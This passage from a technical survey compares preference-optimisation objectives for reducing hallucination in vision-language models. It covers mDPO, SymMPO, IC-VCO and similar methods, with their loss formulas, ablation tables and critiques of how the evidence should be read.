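Random pairs would be an especially useful control for AVES-DPO, which has no image term that could explain its gains. If most of the improvement remained after swapping the chosen and rejected answers in half of its pairs, the checking would have contributed little. Losing the improvement would be good evidence that a plain DPO loss can learn from accurate labels.

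## Adding a loss term that compares images

In IRIS, most of the gain came from the image-contrastive term. The effect of such a term depends on both its formula and the altered image, and part of that effect has little to do with images.

### What the term adds to DPO

In mDPO, Wang and colleagues add the image-contrastive term to DPO and the anchor, all with equal weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mDPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} - \log\sigma\big(\hat r(m_w,q,y_w) - \hat r(m_l,q,y_w)\big).$$

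Purely textual learning can reduce the DPO and anchor losses but not the image-contrastive loss. Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and that tuning changes the chosen answer's log-probability by +2 and the rejected answer's by −3, regardless of the input image. The gap between the rewards is 0.5, so the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.474. The anchor loss falls to 0.598. The image-contrastive loss stays at 0.693 because the chosen answer's reward is 0.2 with either image.

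The image-contrastive term has its own weakness, because its loss can be low even when the chosen answer has become less likely with the real image. Suppose the chosen answer's log-probability instead changes by −1 with the real image and by −20 with the altered one. The gap is now 1.9, so the image-contrastive loss is only 0.139. The anchor loss rises to 0.744 because it penalises the drop in log-probability with the real image.

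The image-contrastive term also overlaps with the anchor. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability with the altered image. At the start of training, mDPO moves the parameters in the direction $3g_w - g_l - g_a$, while DPO plus an anchor moves them in the direction $2g_w - g_l$. The difference, $g_w - g_a$, comes from the image-contrastive term, and its $g_w$ part is what a second anchor would contribute.

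How much this matters depends on how similar the altered image is to the real one. In the earlier example, $\|g_w\|^2 = 4$. If the images have little in common and $g_w \cdot g_a = 1$, the term adds 3 to the change in the chosen answer's log-probability, while a second anchor would add 4. If the images are nearly identical and $g_w \cdot g_a = 3.8$, the term adds only 0.2. Some of mDPO's gain could therefore come from a stronger push towards the chosen answer. Wang and colleagues do not report a run with DPO and a double-weight anchor, which would measure this.

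Training can also reduce the loss term through a shortcut. If every altered image is black or noisy, the model can learn to make detailed answers less likely whenever an image looks damaged. That requires some use of the image, but it doesn't teach the model to check details such as whether there is a fork on the plate.

### Choosing the altered image

Wang and colleagues wanted altered images that fit the answer less well than the original but still resemble it, so the comparison would not be too easy. They tested four kinds of alteration with Bunny, keeping the rest of mDPO the same.

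| Altered image | Object HalBench: answers with an invented object | Object HalBench: invented mentions | MMHalBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop, 0–20% | 27.0% | 4.6% | 2.96 |
| MoCo v2 augmentation | 32.3% | 5.9% | 2.82 |
| Crop, 20–50% | 33.7% | 5.4% | 2.92 |
| Random image | 40.7% | 6.6% | 2.81 |

MoCo v2, a method for training image encoders, uses augmentations to make altered copies of an image that the encoder should treat as the same picture. Wang and colleagues suggest that such copies may not be clearly worse than the original, and that random images are too easy to recognise as wrong.

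With random images, Bunny did no better on the answer-level rate than it had with DPO and an anchor alone (40.3%). Evidently, comparing images can fail to improve that rate if the images are badly chosen. The choice of images mattered much less on MMHalBench, where the scores differ by 0.15 points. The differences among the other three kinds of image are uncertain. With 300 answers per run, the 6.7-point gap between the two crop sizes has a standard error of nearly 4 points.

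The description of the most successful crop is ambiguous. "Cropping less than 20%" of a picture could mean keeping less than 20% of it or removing less than 20%. Wang and colleagues describe the result as having too little visual information, which suggests a small fragment, but also as having parts erased, which suggests a nearly complete picture. The two readings lead to opposite advice about how similar the two images should be, so it is worth checking the code before reusing the method.

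Liu and colleagues ran a broader test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, using both mDPO and their own method, SymMPO. They tried five kinds of altered image:

- a completely black image
- a random crop with half the original width and height
- the original with strong random noise
- a synthetic image, generated from LLaVA's caption of the original
- the most similar other image in the dataset, as measured by CLIP.

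Similar, noisy and synthetic images gave better results than black or cropped ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that a black image has too little information and that a crop may remove what the question is about. Their crops keep a quarter of the picture, which is outside the 0–20% range whether that range refers to the part kept or the part removed, so their result doesn't contradict the earlier one. The good result for noisy images suggests that the damaged-image shortcut is not always a serious problem.

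In *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) argue that even similar and synthetic images are too easy to tell from the original, because they differ in style and background as well as in the relevant detail. Their method edits the original instead. A vision-language model, QwenVL-Plus, picks one detail to change, such as an object's colour, and rewrites the answer to match. An image editor then makes the change, and QwenVL-Plus checks the result. The average CLIP similarity to the original, out of 100, was 94.7 for edited images and 72.9 for synthetic ones.

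Replacing synthetic images with edited ones raised the average score over five benchmarks by 0.08 to 1.23 points across all six training methods and both models tested. One of the six methods was plain DPO, which doesn't compare images, and it gained 0.08 points on one model and 1.11 on the other. Each edited image comes with a new answer, so part of the benefit must come from better answer pairs.

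The editing is feasible on one GPU, taking 14 seconds per image, or about 83 hours for 21,400 images. However, only 828 of the 19,453 finished samples change a relation between objects. The same model also plans and checks the edits, so it may miss its own mistakes.

### The objection from DPO's derivation

The image-contrastive term in mDPO drops the remainder $c$, the amount by which $\beta\log Z$ for the real image exceeds that for the altered one. With $u$ as the difference between the two implicit rewards, DPO's derivation gives

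$$\mathcal{L}^* = -\log\sigma(u + c), \qquad \nabla\mathcal{L}^* = -\sigma(-u-c)\,\nabla u,$$

whereas the gradient of the term in mDPO is $-\sigma(-u)\,\nabla u$.

In Liu and colleagues' derivation, $c$ is constant during training because $Z$ is a sum over the reference model's probabilities and the hidden rewards. Dropping $c$ changes only how strongly each pair affects training and for how long. With $c = 0$, a pair's weight falls to 0.1 when $u$ reaches 2.2. It should fall that far at $u = 1.2$ if $c = 1$ and at $u = 3.2$ if $c = -1$, so training with the simplified loss would continue too long on pairs with positive $c$ and slow down too early on pairs with negative $c$. Liu and colleagues expect this to make the model rely too much on uninformative images and reason too little about complex ones.

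There is also an argument for setting $c$ to zero. Preferences between answers to the same image determine the rewards only up to a constant for that image, since adding 5 to every answer's reward changes no preference. The implicit reward is one valid choice, and with it

$$Z(m,q) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid m,q)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid m,q)} = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid m,q) = 1$$

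for every image, so $c = 0$. Showing that $c$ should have some other value would require preferences that compare answers across images. mDPO has no such data, because it simply assumes that the answer deserves a higher reward with the original image. On this view, dropping $c$ is an assumption about how rewards compare across images, and only experiments can show whether it is a good one.

### Two images and two answers

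Some methods respond by using two images, $m$ and $m'$, with a correct answer for each, $y$ and $y'$. For example, $m$ might show a red sofa and $m'$ a blue one. S-VCO, as Deng and colleagues describe it, applies the image comparison in both directions. With the question left out for brevity, its main loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(m,y) - \hat r(m',y)\big) - \log\sigma\big(\hat r(m',y') - \hat r(m,y')\big).$$

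S-VCO takes its altered images from an image generator and also trains on text-only samples.

Comparing in both directions blocks the damaged-image shortcut, because making every detailed answer less likely with $m'$ lowers one half of the loss but raises the other. The two-way comparison also reduces the problem with $Z$, because the dropped remainder is $c$ in one half and $-c$ in the other. If $c = 1$ and all the implicit rewards are zero, the correct weights are 0.27 and 0.73, while the simplified loss uses 0.5 for both. Both pairs sum to 1, so the total weight is correct in this case, but the split between the halves is wrong.

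SymMPO uses the same four rewards but groups them by image:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(m,y) - \hat r(m,y')\big) - \log\sigma\big(\hat r(m',y') - \hat r(m',y)\big).$$

Each half is an ordinary DPO loss that compares two answers to one image, so $Z$ cancels exactly. Both halves use the same two answers, but with opposite preferences.

A model that learns only from the words cannot reduce the loss on such a pair. Its reward gap between $y$ and $y'$ is the same number $G$ for every image, so the gaps in the two halves are $G$ and $-G$. The total loss, $-\log\sigma(G) - \log\sigma(-G)$, is lowest at $G = 0$, where it equals 1.386, the same as before tuning. If the model learns to favour $y$ by 0.7, the loss rises to 1.506. A model that uses the images and favours the correct answer for each image by 0.7 has a loss of 0.806.

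SymMPO's pair loss is generic in form, and the comparison between images comes entirely from the data. If reversed pairs are available, plain DPO is enough to prevent the model from learning a preference that ignores the image, without an image-contrastive term.

The full SymMPO also includes DPO on separately written rejected answers, an anchor for each image, and a penalty on the squared difference between the two margins. In a model that ignores the image, the margins have opposite signs, so this penalty is positive whenever the model favours one answer. But its weight is only 0.0001, so margins that differ by 20 in log-probability add 0.04 to the loss.

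Reversed pairs do not guarantee that the model looks at the right detail, because it only has to recognise which of the two images it was shown, and any visible difference may be enough. In one of Liu and colleagues' training examples, the original shows a rocky outcrop in a green forest and the similar image shows a fallen log among autumn leaves. A model could tell the two apart by colour alone. Edited images make this harder because most of the picture stays the same.

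The method also needs an accurate answer for every altered image, but most questions have no meaningful answer when the image is black. Liu and colleagues give this as a likely reason why SymMPO did worse than mDPO with black images, although it did better with the other four kinds of altered image.

IC-VCO, the method that Deng and colleagues propose, shows the model both images at once. An added instruction tells it to answer about the first or the second. Let $M$ be the pair of images and $q_m$ the question with an instruction pointing to $m$. The loss is

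$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(M,q_m,y) - \hat r(M,q_m,y')\big),$$

and a mirrored term with the instruction pointing to $m'$ prefers $y'$. The whole input is the same on both sides, so $Z$ cancels here too. The order of the images is random, which means that the words "first" and "second" don't reveal the correct answer.

Because users usually supply one image, IC-VCO also trains on single images with DPO, using the two-image comparison to guide this training. If the model assigns the correct preference a probability of 0.8 with both images and 0.6 with one, an extra loss term pulls the single-image probability towards 0.8. The term is inactive when the two-image probability is below 0.5 or lower than the single-image probability.

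The two-image comparison has a position bias. Its accuracy was 8.4 points higher when the instruction pointed to the second image. Little of this bias carried over to single images, where the difference was 0.6 points. IC-VCO also needs anchors. Removing them lowered the average score more than removing any other component. This may be because the edited answers share nearly all their words, which can make displacement more likely if the model also represents the answers similarly.

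### Does the mismatch in $Z$ matter?

Deng and colleagues tested this by comparing plain DPO with a version that uses only the image comparison. The image-only version averaged 1.97 points lower across five benchmarks when it used synthetic images, and 0.56 points lower when it used edited ones. They attribute the difference to the mismatch in $Z$.

But the image-only version also never compares two answers to the same image, and the model needs that comparison when it answers a question. Suppose the implicit rewards after tuning are as follows.

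| | Reward of $y$ | Reward of $y'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Image $m$ ($y$ is correct) | 1 | 2 |
| Image $m'$ ($y'$ is correct) | 0 | 3 |

Each answer's reward is 1 point higher with its own image than with the other, so both image comparisons are satisfied. But tuning has favoured the wrong answer for $m$. Plain DPO would penalise this, because the gap between the answers for $m$ is −1. The image-only version could therefore score lower even if $Z$ were the same for every image.

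The smaller difference with edited images is consistent with both explanations. On Deng and colleagues' account, it arises because more similar images should have more similar values of $Z$. On the alternative account, it arises because answers that share most of their words leave less room for one to become more likely relative to the other, regardless of the image.

In a second experiment, Deng and colleagues kept both images in the input and compared the same answer under the two instructions. This also lowered the score, but by less. The experiment has the same limitation as the first because it also replaces a comparison between answers. Their mDPO results are more relevant in practice because mDPO keeps that comparison. Despite the mismatch, mDPO scored higher than plain DPO on both datasets.

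A better test would keep the whole mDPO loss and add a fixed offset inside the image term, for example −1, 0 or 1. If the scores barely changed, omitting $c$ probably matters little. This test wouldn't cover offsets that vary from pair to pair, but it would require no estimate of $Z$.

### Training on images with an object masked out

DPO can also use an altered image without comparing it with the original. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HII-DPO*, observe that models often mention objects typical of a scene, such as a sink in a kitchen, even after they have been removed from the picture. Their method finds an object with an object detector and masks it, repeating this until the detector no longer finds it. The model then describes the masked image ten times, and the method keeps the image if at least five descriptions mention the missing object.

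The training pairs come from the model's descriptions of these images. The chosen and rejected answers share the same opening and differ in one sentence, and only the rejected version of that sentence mentions an absent object. The loss is ordinary DPO, with the masked image as the input for both answers.

Unlike SymMPO's pairs, these have no reversed counterpart, so the model could reduce the loss by mentioning sinks less often in all kitchens, including those with sinks. Adding the unmasked image with the preference reversed would prevent this. Yang, Guo and colleagues don't report object coverage, which would help show whether this is a problem.

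They also tried an image-contrastive term that treats the unmasked original as better than the masked image. They added the masked images to the training data of SENTINEL, an earlier method that also compares single sentences after a shared opening. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The masked-object test uses about 800 other images from which the method had removed an object, and the rate is the share of descriptions that mention the removed object.

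| Training | Object HalBench: with an invented object | AMBER: with a hallucination | Masked-object test | VQAv2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 35.5% | 68.6% | 78.5% |
| SENTINEL | 5.5% | 14.6% | 38.8% | 78.4% |
| HII-DPO (ordinary DPO on masked images) | 4.0% | 13.5% | 18.8% | 77.8% |
| SENTINEL with masked images in an image-contrastive term | 1.5% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 77.0% |

The image-contrastive version has the lowest hallucination rates by a clear margin, and its rate on AMBER is about half that of HII-DPO. That is encouraging evidence for comparing images, but the two versions have different training data. Running ordinary DPO on SENTINEL's pairs and the masked-image pairs together would show how much of the advantage comes from comparing images.

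The lower rates came with lower accuracy than SENTINEL's, by 1.4 points on VQAv2, a test of general questions about images, and by 1.3 on ScienceQA. Yang, Guo and colleagues point out that most of the chosen answer is still true of the masked image. The term makes those true statements less likely too, which could make the model briefer and more cautious. Symmetric pairs reduce this problem by giving the altered image its own correct answer.

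### The same idea with sound and text

Models that process video and sound can ignore either one. *OMNIDPO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds two comparisons to DPO, one between the original video and a noisy version, and one between the original audio and a noisy version. Each has the same form as mDPO's image term.

Their ablation on Qwen2.5-Omni suggests that training with only one of the comparisons can make the model more sensitive to one input at the expense of another. CMM, a hallucination benchmark, includes questions that test for false associations between sound and language. When these questions asked about things that were absent, the untuned model correctly said "no" 78.0% of the time. Training with only the video comparison lowered this to 63.0%. Training with only the audio comparison raised it to 82.5%, but lowered the corresponding figure for vision and language from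 86.5% to 82.5%. The full method, which also includes DPO on answer pairs, improved both, to 83.5% and 89.5%.

Chaubey, Pang and Soleymani (2026), in *MoD-DPO*, address this directly. For a question about the video $v$, they add two terms to the objective behind DPO:

$$\beta_{\text{sens}}\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid a,v,q)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid a,v',q)\big) - \beta_{\text{inv}}\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid a,v,q)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid a',v,q)\big).$$

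Here $a$ is the audio, and $v'$ and $a'$ are corrupted versions of the video and audio. Training maximises the objective, so the left-hand term rewards the model for changing its answers when the video is corrupted, and the right-hand term penalises it for changing them when only the audio is corrupted. For a question about sound, the video and audio swap roles. Chaubey and colleagues keep $\beta_{\text{inv}}$ smaller than $\beta_{\text{sens}}$ because the input the question isn't about is sometimes useful. For example, the sound of barking is evidence of a dog in the video.

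Ko and colleagues' context-calibrated DPO compares inputs with and without a caption. Let $x$ be the image, question and caption, let $x'$ be the same input without the caption, and let $M$ now stand for the reward margin. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x) - \lambda_c \log\sigma\big(M(x) - M(x')\big) + \lambda_u\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x').$$

Each margin compares two answers to the same input, so $Z$ cancels within each margin. The same formula could compare a real image with an altered one without the mismatch that affects mDPO. A model that learned only from the words would have the same margin with either image, so the middle term would stay at its starting value.

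The last term has a similar role to mDPO's anchor. A margin of 0.5 with the caption and −1.4 without it would satisfy the comparison, even though the model prefers the wrong answer without the caption. In Ko and colleagues' ablation, adding the comparison alone left LLaVA-1.5-7B's answer-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench at 5.9%, the same as DPO with captions. Adding both terms lowered it to 4.8%.

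Ko and colleagues also varied which part of the input they altered, using Qwen2-VL-Instruct-2B.

| Altered input in the comparison | Object HalBench: with an invented object | AMBER: with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| None (DPO with captions) | 2.5% | 17.5% |
| Noisy image | 1.7% | 18.1% |
| No image | 1.6% | 18.2% |
| Random caption | 1.6% | 17.1% |
| No caption | 1.6% | 16.1% |

Altering the image was no better than altering the caption on Object HalBench, and slightly worse on AMBER. The differences are small, since 0.9 points on Object HalBench is about three answers out of 300. The loss may also put the image versions at a disadvantage, because its last term trains the model to prefer the chosen answer under the altered input. In the version that removes the image, the loss therefore partly trains the model to answer without one.

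The method also helped a text-only model. Ko and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Instruct-1.5B by comparing the margin with and without the question. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, was 25.9%, compared with 24.1% for DPO. Some of the benefit of comparing inputs may therefore be unrelated to vision.

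## Comparing the objectives on the same training data

mDPO usually beats DPO, but it adds an anchor as well as an image-contrastive term, so its lead does not show which of them helped. Answering that takes runs that share a base model and a set of preference pairs and differ by one term.

### Adding one term at a time

Wang and colleagues trained Bunny with every combination of the two terms, using the same pairs and settings each time.

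| Training | MMHalBench score | MMHalBench hallucination rate | Object HalBench: answers with an invented object | Object HalBench: invented mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% | 7.6% |
| DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 53% | 40.3% | 7.1% |
| DPO and image term | 2.50 | 48% | 34.3% | 5.7% |
| DPO and both (mDPO) | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% | 4.6% |

The gain from using both terms is larger than the sum of the gains from each alone. The difference is called the interaction.

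| Measure | Anchor alone | Image term alone | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMHalBench score | +0.08 | +0.22 | +0.38 | +0.68 |
| MMHalBench hallucination rate, points | −3 | −8 | −3 | −14 |
| Object HalBench answers, points | −4.0 | −10.0 | −3.3 | −17.3 |
| Object HalBench mentions, points | −0.5 | −1.9 | −0.6 | −3.0 |

On the three hallucination rates, the anchor alone achieves about 20% of mDPO's improvement and the image term alone about 60%. This is the clearest evidence that an anchor cannot replace an image comparison, at least for this model and these pairs.

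More than half of the gain in MMHalBench score comes from the interaction between the anchor and the image-contrastive loss. An interaction is plausible because the image-contrastive loss allows the chosen answer's likelihood to fall, and the anchor penalises those falls. But the interaction estimate combines four noisy averages, and the interaction accounts for only about a fifth of the gain on the other measures.

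Using random images as the altered images removed the image term's benefit on Object HalBench's answer-level rate but did much less harm on MMHalBench. mDPO still scored 2.81 with random images, compared with 2.36 for the anchor alone, so the image term kept three quarters of its contribution. This may be because the MMHalBench gain comes partly from the term's extra push towards the chosen answer, which should be strongest when the two images have little in common.

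mDPO also made Bunny mention fewer real objects. On AMBER, the share of descriptions with a hallucination fell from 58.9% under DPO to 37.7%, but object coverage fell from 74.1% to 67.4%. For every 100 objects present, the model mentioned about 3 fewer invented objects and nearly 7 fewer real ones. LLaVA-1.5-7B had a similar trade-off on a smaller scale, with about 1.4 fewer invented objects and 2.7 fewer real ones. Wang and colleagues call the loss of coverage minor. They did not run AMBER on the versions with a single added term, so either term could have caused it.

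*Modality-Fair Preference Optimization for Trustworthy MLLM Alignment* reports a similar ablation on LLaVA-1.5-7B, trained on human-corrected pairs from RLHF-V. Its objective combines DPO, an image-contrastive term and a "margin loss" with the same formula as mDPO's anchor. The method alters the image more selectively than cropping does. It ranks the words of the chosen answer by importance, uses a segmentation model to locate the image regions that match the top-ranked words, and adds diffusion noise only there. If it finds no matching region, it adds noise to the whole image. Training starts with examples on which the model is confident and moves to those on which it is uncertain.

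| Training | MMHalBench score | MMHalBench hallucination rate | Object HalBench: answers with an invented object | Object HalBench: invented mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.07 | 59% | 53.6% | 25.2% |
| DPO and anchor | 2.46 | 53% | 21.9% | 10.9% |
| Image term and anchor, no DPO | 2.34 | 56% | 24.4% | 13.1% |
| DPO and image term | 2.61 | 50% | 16.9% | 7.9% |
| All three | 2.69 | 49% | 13.4% | 6.6% |

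Here the generic objective, DPO with an anchor, lowered the answer-level rate by 31.7 points, most of the full method's 40.2-point reduction. Adding the image term removed another 8.5 points, while adding the anchor to DPO and the image term removed 3.5. As with Bunny, the image term contributed more than the anchor, but its share of the total reduction was smaller. No run used DPO alone, so the anchor's share of the 31.7 points is unknown.

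The run without DPO used no rejected answers, yet it cut the rate to 24.4%. Both of its terms make the human-corrected answers more likely given the real image, so much of the improvement may come from learning those answers rather than from comparing them with worse ones. OPA-DPO's supervised step also used no rejected answers and had a similar effect on the same model.

Jiang and colleagues also varied where they added the noise. With noise over the whole image, the full method's answer-level rate was 21.7%, essentially the same as for DPO and the anchor without any image term. The rate was 16.5% with noise on a random 20% of the image and 13.4% with noise on the selected regions. These results agree with the random-image result for Bunny. A poorly chosen altered image requires extra computation and does no better than an anchor.

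They also retrained mDPO on the same RLHF-V pairs. Its answer-level rate was 29.3%, 7.4 points worse than their own run with DPO and an anchor, even though mDPO contains both terms. It did slightly better on invented mentions (9.2% compared with 10.9%). The cropped images may have done harm, but the training order probably differed as well. Without the easy-to-hard order, the full method's rate rose from 13.4% to 16.0%, so training order could explain part of the gap but not all.

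Strengthening the anchor did not help in this experiment. Giving it five times the weight of the other terms raised the answer-level rate from 13.4% to 14.5%, and increasing its threshold from 0 to 0.2 or 0.4 raised the rate to about 16%. All of these runs included the image term, so they do not show whether a stronger anchor could compensate for removing it.

### When DPO invents fewer objects than mDPO

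Liu and colleagues retrained DPO and mDPO alongside SymMPO on two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, using the same 21,400 image-question pairs and the same settings. Their results conflict with those for Bunny. The table gives the scores for the 7-billion-parameter model, including scores for versions of SymMPO with one part removed.

| Training | Object HalBench: answers with an invented object | Object HalBench: invented mentions | MMHalBench score | MMHalBench hallucination rate | AMBER yes/no: accuracy / F1 |
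|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5% | 27.9% | 2.26 | 56.2% | 71.8% / 74.5% |
| DPO | 12.9% | 8.8% | 2.44 | 49.0% | 71.3% / 82.6% |
| mDPO | 19.9% | 10.1% | 2.71 | 50.0% | 80.6% / 86.3% |
| SymMPO | 19.5% | 9.7% | 2.89 | 42.7% | 82.6% / 87.7% |
| SymMPO without the pair loss | 18.1% | 10.6% | 2.53 | 50.0% | 81.7% / 87.1% |
| SymMPO without the margin penalty | 21.1% | 11.0% | 2.40 | 54.2% | 82.0% / 87.3% |
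| SymMPO without the anchor | 21.6% | 11.6% | 2.39 | 59.4% | 79.5% / 87.4% |

DPO had the lowest rates of invented objects, and mDPO's answer-level rate was 7 points higher. The pattern was the same for the 13-billion-parameter model, with 15.4% for DPO and 20.9% for mDPO. On MMHalBench, mDPO raised the score by nearly 0.3 at both model sizes but left the hallucination rate about the same as DPO's, so its answers became more informative but not more accurate.

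Liu and colleagues suggest that the training data explain the poor Object HalBench results. An open vision-language model captioned each image, and a language model used the caption to separate true claims from false ones. They say these captions cover objects and the overall scene better than fine detail, which adds noise to the preference pairs. But Object HalBench counts objects, which by their account the captions cover well. DPO also used these pairs and did best, so noise alone cannot explain why the methods that use a second image did worse.

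DPO may instead have made the model mention fewer objects. Dividing the answer-level rate by the mention-level rate gives a rough index of how many objects each answer mentions, provided that hallucinating answers contain similar numbers of invented objects. At 7B the index is 1.5 for DPO and 2.0 for mDPO, which would mean that DPO's answers mention about a quarter fewer objects. But at 13B the difference is only 6%, too small to explain DPO's lead. Liu and colleagues report only the yes/no part of AMBER, which does not measure coverage.

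mDPO's largest advantage is in AMBER accuracy, where it leads DPO by 9.3 points at 7B and 14.6 at 13B. This probably overstates the difference. If a share $a$ of the answers is correct, F1 is highest when all the correct answers are true positives, which gives

$$F_1 \le \frac{2a}{1+a}.$$

At 13B, DPO has a reported F1 of 84.6%, but its accuracy of 69.2% would limit F1 to 81.8% if both figures cover the same answers. The mismatch may be because some answers were neither a clear yes nor a clear no. A scoring script could count those as wrong for accuracy but not as false positives for F1. DPO's low accuracy would then partly reflect the form of its answers. On F1, mDPO leads by only 3.7 points at 7B and 4.2 at 13B.

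SymMPO without the pair loss is close to a test of DPO plus an anchor, but it still uses the second image in two ways. The margin penalty, which has a tiny weight, compares the two answers' rewards under both images. One half of the anchor raises the likelihood of the second image's correct answer, given that image. This half involves no comparison, so it works like an ordinary anchor on an additional training example.

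This nearly generic version did about as well as mDPO. Its answer-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench was slightly lower, and its AMBER scores were slightly better. On MMHalBench, its hallucination rate was the same, but its score was 0.18 lower. The improvement over DPO on AMBER therefore does not seem to require mDPO's image term. It does not strictly require an anchor either, since SymMPO reached 79.5% accuracy without one.

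The full SymMPO did better on MMHalBench. Adding the pair loss to the nearly generic version lowered the hallucination rate from 50.0% to 42.7%. Adding the anchor to the other parts lowered it much more, from 59.4% to 42.7%, so the anchor appears more important here, the reverse of the result for Bunny. But removing the margin penalty also raised the rate by 11.5 points, a surprisingly large effect for such a lightly weighted term, even though it could matter late in training, when the other gradients have become small. This is a reason not to read much into the exact size of any of these changes on a 96-question benchmark.

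### A nearly generic objective on newer models

Deng and colleagues compared six training methods on two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave and the stronger LLaVA-OneVision. They ran each method once with synthetic altered images and once with edited ones. Every model first received supervised training on the correct answers, as in OPA-DPO.

Their DPO baseline uses the DPO loss, but unlike the usual baseline, its training data already contain a comparison between images. Each training sample contains two images and a correct answer for each, with no separately written wrong answers. DPO therefore seems to use each image's correct answer as the rejected answer for the other image. These are SymMPO's reversed pairs, which a model cannot learn from the text alone.

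Deng and colleagues also changed the SymMPO baseline, removing its DPO term on separately written rejected answers so that every method uses the same annotations. The baseline keeps the reversed-pair loss, the anchors and the lightly weighted margin penalty. Apart from that penalty, this reduced SymMPO is their DPO baseline plus an anchor, so comparing the two provides the test needed in light of the mDPO results. The scores are averages over five benchmarks.

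| Base model and altered images | Untuned | DPO | Reduced SymMPO | mDPO | IC-VCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interleave, synthetic | 59.14 | 60.32 | 61.50 | 61.64 | 62.83 |
| Interleave, edited | 59.14 | 60.40 | 62.11 | 62.02 | 63.35 |
| OneVision, synthetic | 62.46 | 64.97 | 65.88 | 65.70 | 66.26 |
| OneVision, edited | 62.46 | 66.08 | 66.13 | 66.24 | 66.82 |

mDPO beat DPO in all four settings, by between 0.16 and 1.62 points. Reduced SymMPO also beat DPO in all four, and it never differed from mDPO by more than 0.18. It scored higher than mDPO twice and lower twice. So when the pairs themselves contrast images, DPO with an anchor appears to match mDPO, and the image-contrastive term adds nothing measurable.

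The scores on individual skills support this reading. With synthetic images, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on AMBER questions about whether an object exists was 92.4% after DPO, 95.8% after reduced SymMPO and 95.7% after mDPO. On questions about relations between objects, the corresponding figures were 82.9%, 75.5% and 74.8%. The two methods with an anchor thus scored higher than DPO on existence and lower on relations, as they did in the other three settings. Removing the anchors from IC-VCO lowered accuracy on existence by 1.8 points and raised it on relations by 3.1. An anchor seems to improve accuracy on existence but reduce it on relations, which the overall average does not show.

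However, the match is not exact. If Deng and colleagues kept SymMPO's original weights, its anchor has twice as much weight relative to the pair loss as mDPO's. They also split each sample into two for DPO and mDPO but not for SymMPO, so SymMPO may have had fewer training steps. The benchmarks use only yes/no and multiple-choice questions, so the result does not show that models trained with the two objectives hallucinate equally few objects in long descriptions.

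Other ways of using the second image had mixed results. V-DPO, which also trains on contrasting images, stayed within 0.23 points of DPO in every setting. S-VCO, whose main loss compares images in both directions, gained between 0.26 and 1.03 points over DPO. It did not show the anchor's consistent drop on relation questions, so its gains probably have a different source.

IC-VCO, which shows the model both images at once, beat reduced SymMPO by 0.38 to 1.33 points on average. This is the best evidence in the study that comparing images adds something beyond reversed pairs and an anchor. But much of the lead comes from BLINK, a test of general visual perception. With Interleave and synthetic images, IC-VCO scored 4.1 points higher on BLINK, which accounts for about 60% of its average lead in that setting. Its advantage on hallucination is therefore smaller than its average lead.

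The ablation of IC-VCO on Interleave with edited images can be split in the same way as for Bunny. Removing the anchors lowered the score by 2.20 points, to 61.15. Removing the single-image part of the loss lowered it by 0.66 points, and removing either of the other two components lowered it by about 0.3.

| Edited images, Interleave | Without an anchor | With an anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed pairs, one image at a time | 60.40 (DPO) | 62.11 (reduced SymMPO) |
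| Both images shown together | 61.15 (IC-VCO without anchors) | 63.35 (IC-VCO) |

The anchor alone added 1.71 points, and showing both images without the anchor added 0.75, with an interaction of 0.49. For Bunny, however, the image term contributed more than the anchor. This could be because Bunny's DPO pairs contained no contrasting images, so the image term introduced that contrast, whereas Deng and colleagues' DPO baseline already had it.

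Better training pairs can sometimes raise scores as much as a better loss. On LLaVA-OneVision, DPO with edited images scored 66.08, above the 65.70 for mDPO with synthetic images. On Interleave, DPO with edited images scored 60.40, below mDPO's 61.64. Training on edited samples also used token masks, which restrict the single-image preference score to the words describing the edited detail. Part of any gain from edited data may therefore come from this generic change to the loss.

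### Image terms without an anchor

*RE-ALIGN* (Xing, Wang et al., 2025) compares DPO with rDPO, a loss that adds an image-contrastive term but no anchor. This is one of the cleaner tests of the image term, because both runs used the same pairs and the term was the only change to the loss.

The pairs come from 11,000 images. GPT-4o mini writes the chosen answer, then masks the words in it that refer to objects, attributes or relations. A vision-language model fills in the gaps, given a similar image from the dataset. If the new answer differs enough from the chosen one, it becomes the rejected answer. rDPO also uses the similar image as its altered image.

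| Base model and training | POPE, random | POPE, popular | POPE, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, untuned | 88.14 | 87.23 | 85.10 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO | 88.18 | 87.30 | 85.23 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, rDPO | 88.65 | 87.43 | 85.16 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, untuned | 88.83 | 87.93 | 86.43 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, DPO | 88.93 | 88.03 | 86.47 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, rDPO | 90.55 | 89.20 | 87.03 |

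DPO barely changed either model. Adding the image term improved LLaVA-1.6 by 0.56 to 1.62 points. It improved LLaVA-1.5 by less than half a point on two parts of POPE and slightly lowered its score on the third. Xing and colleagues conclude that rDPO consistently outperforms DPO. That is fair for LLaVA-1.6 and for most of the general benchmarks, but it overstates the hallucination results for LLaVA-1.5.

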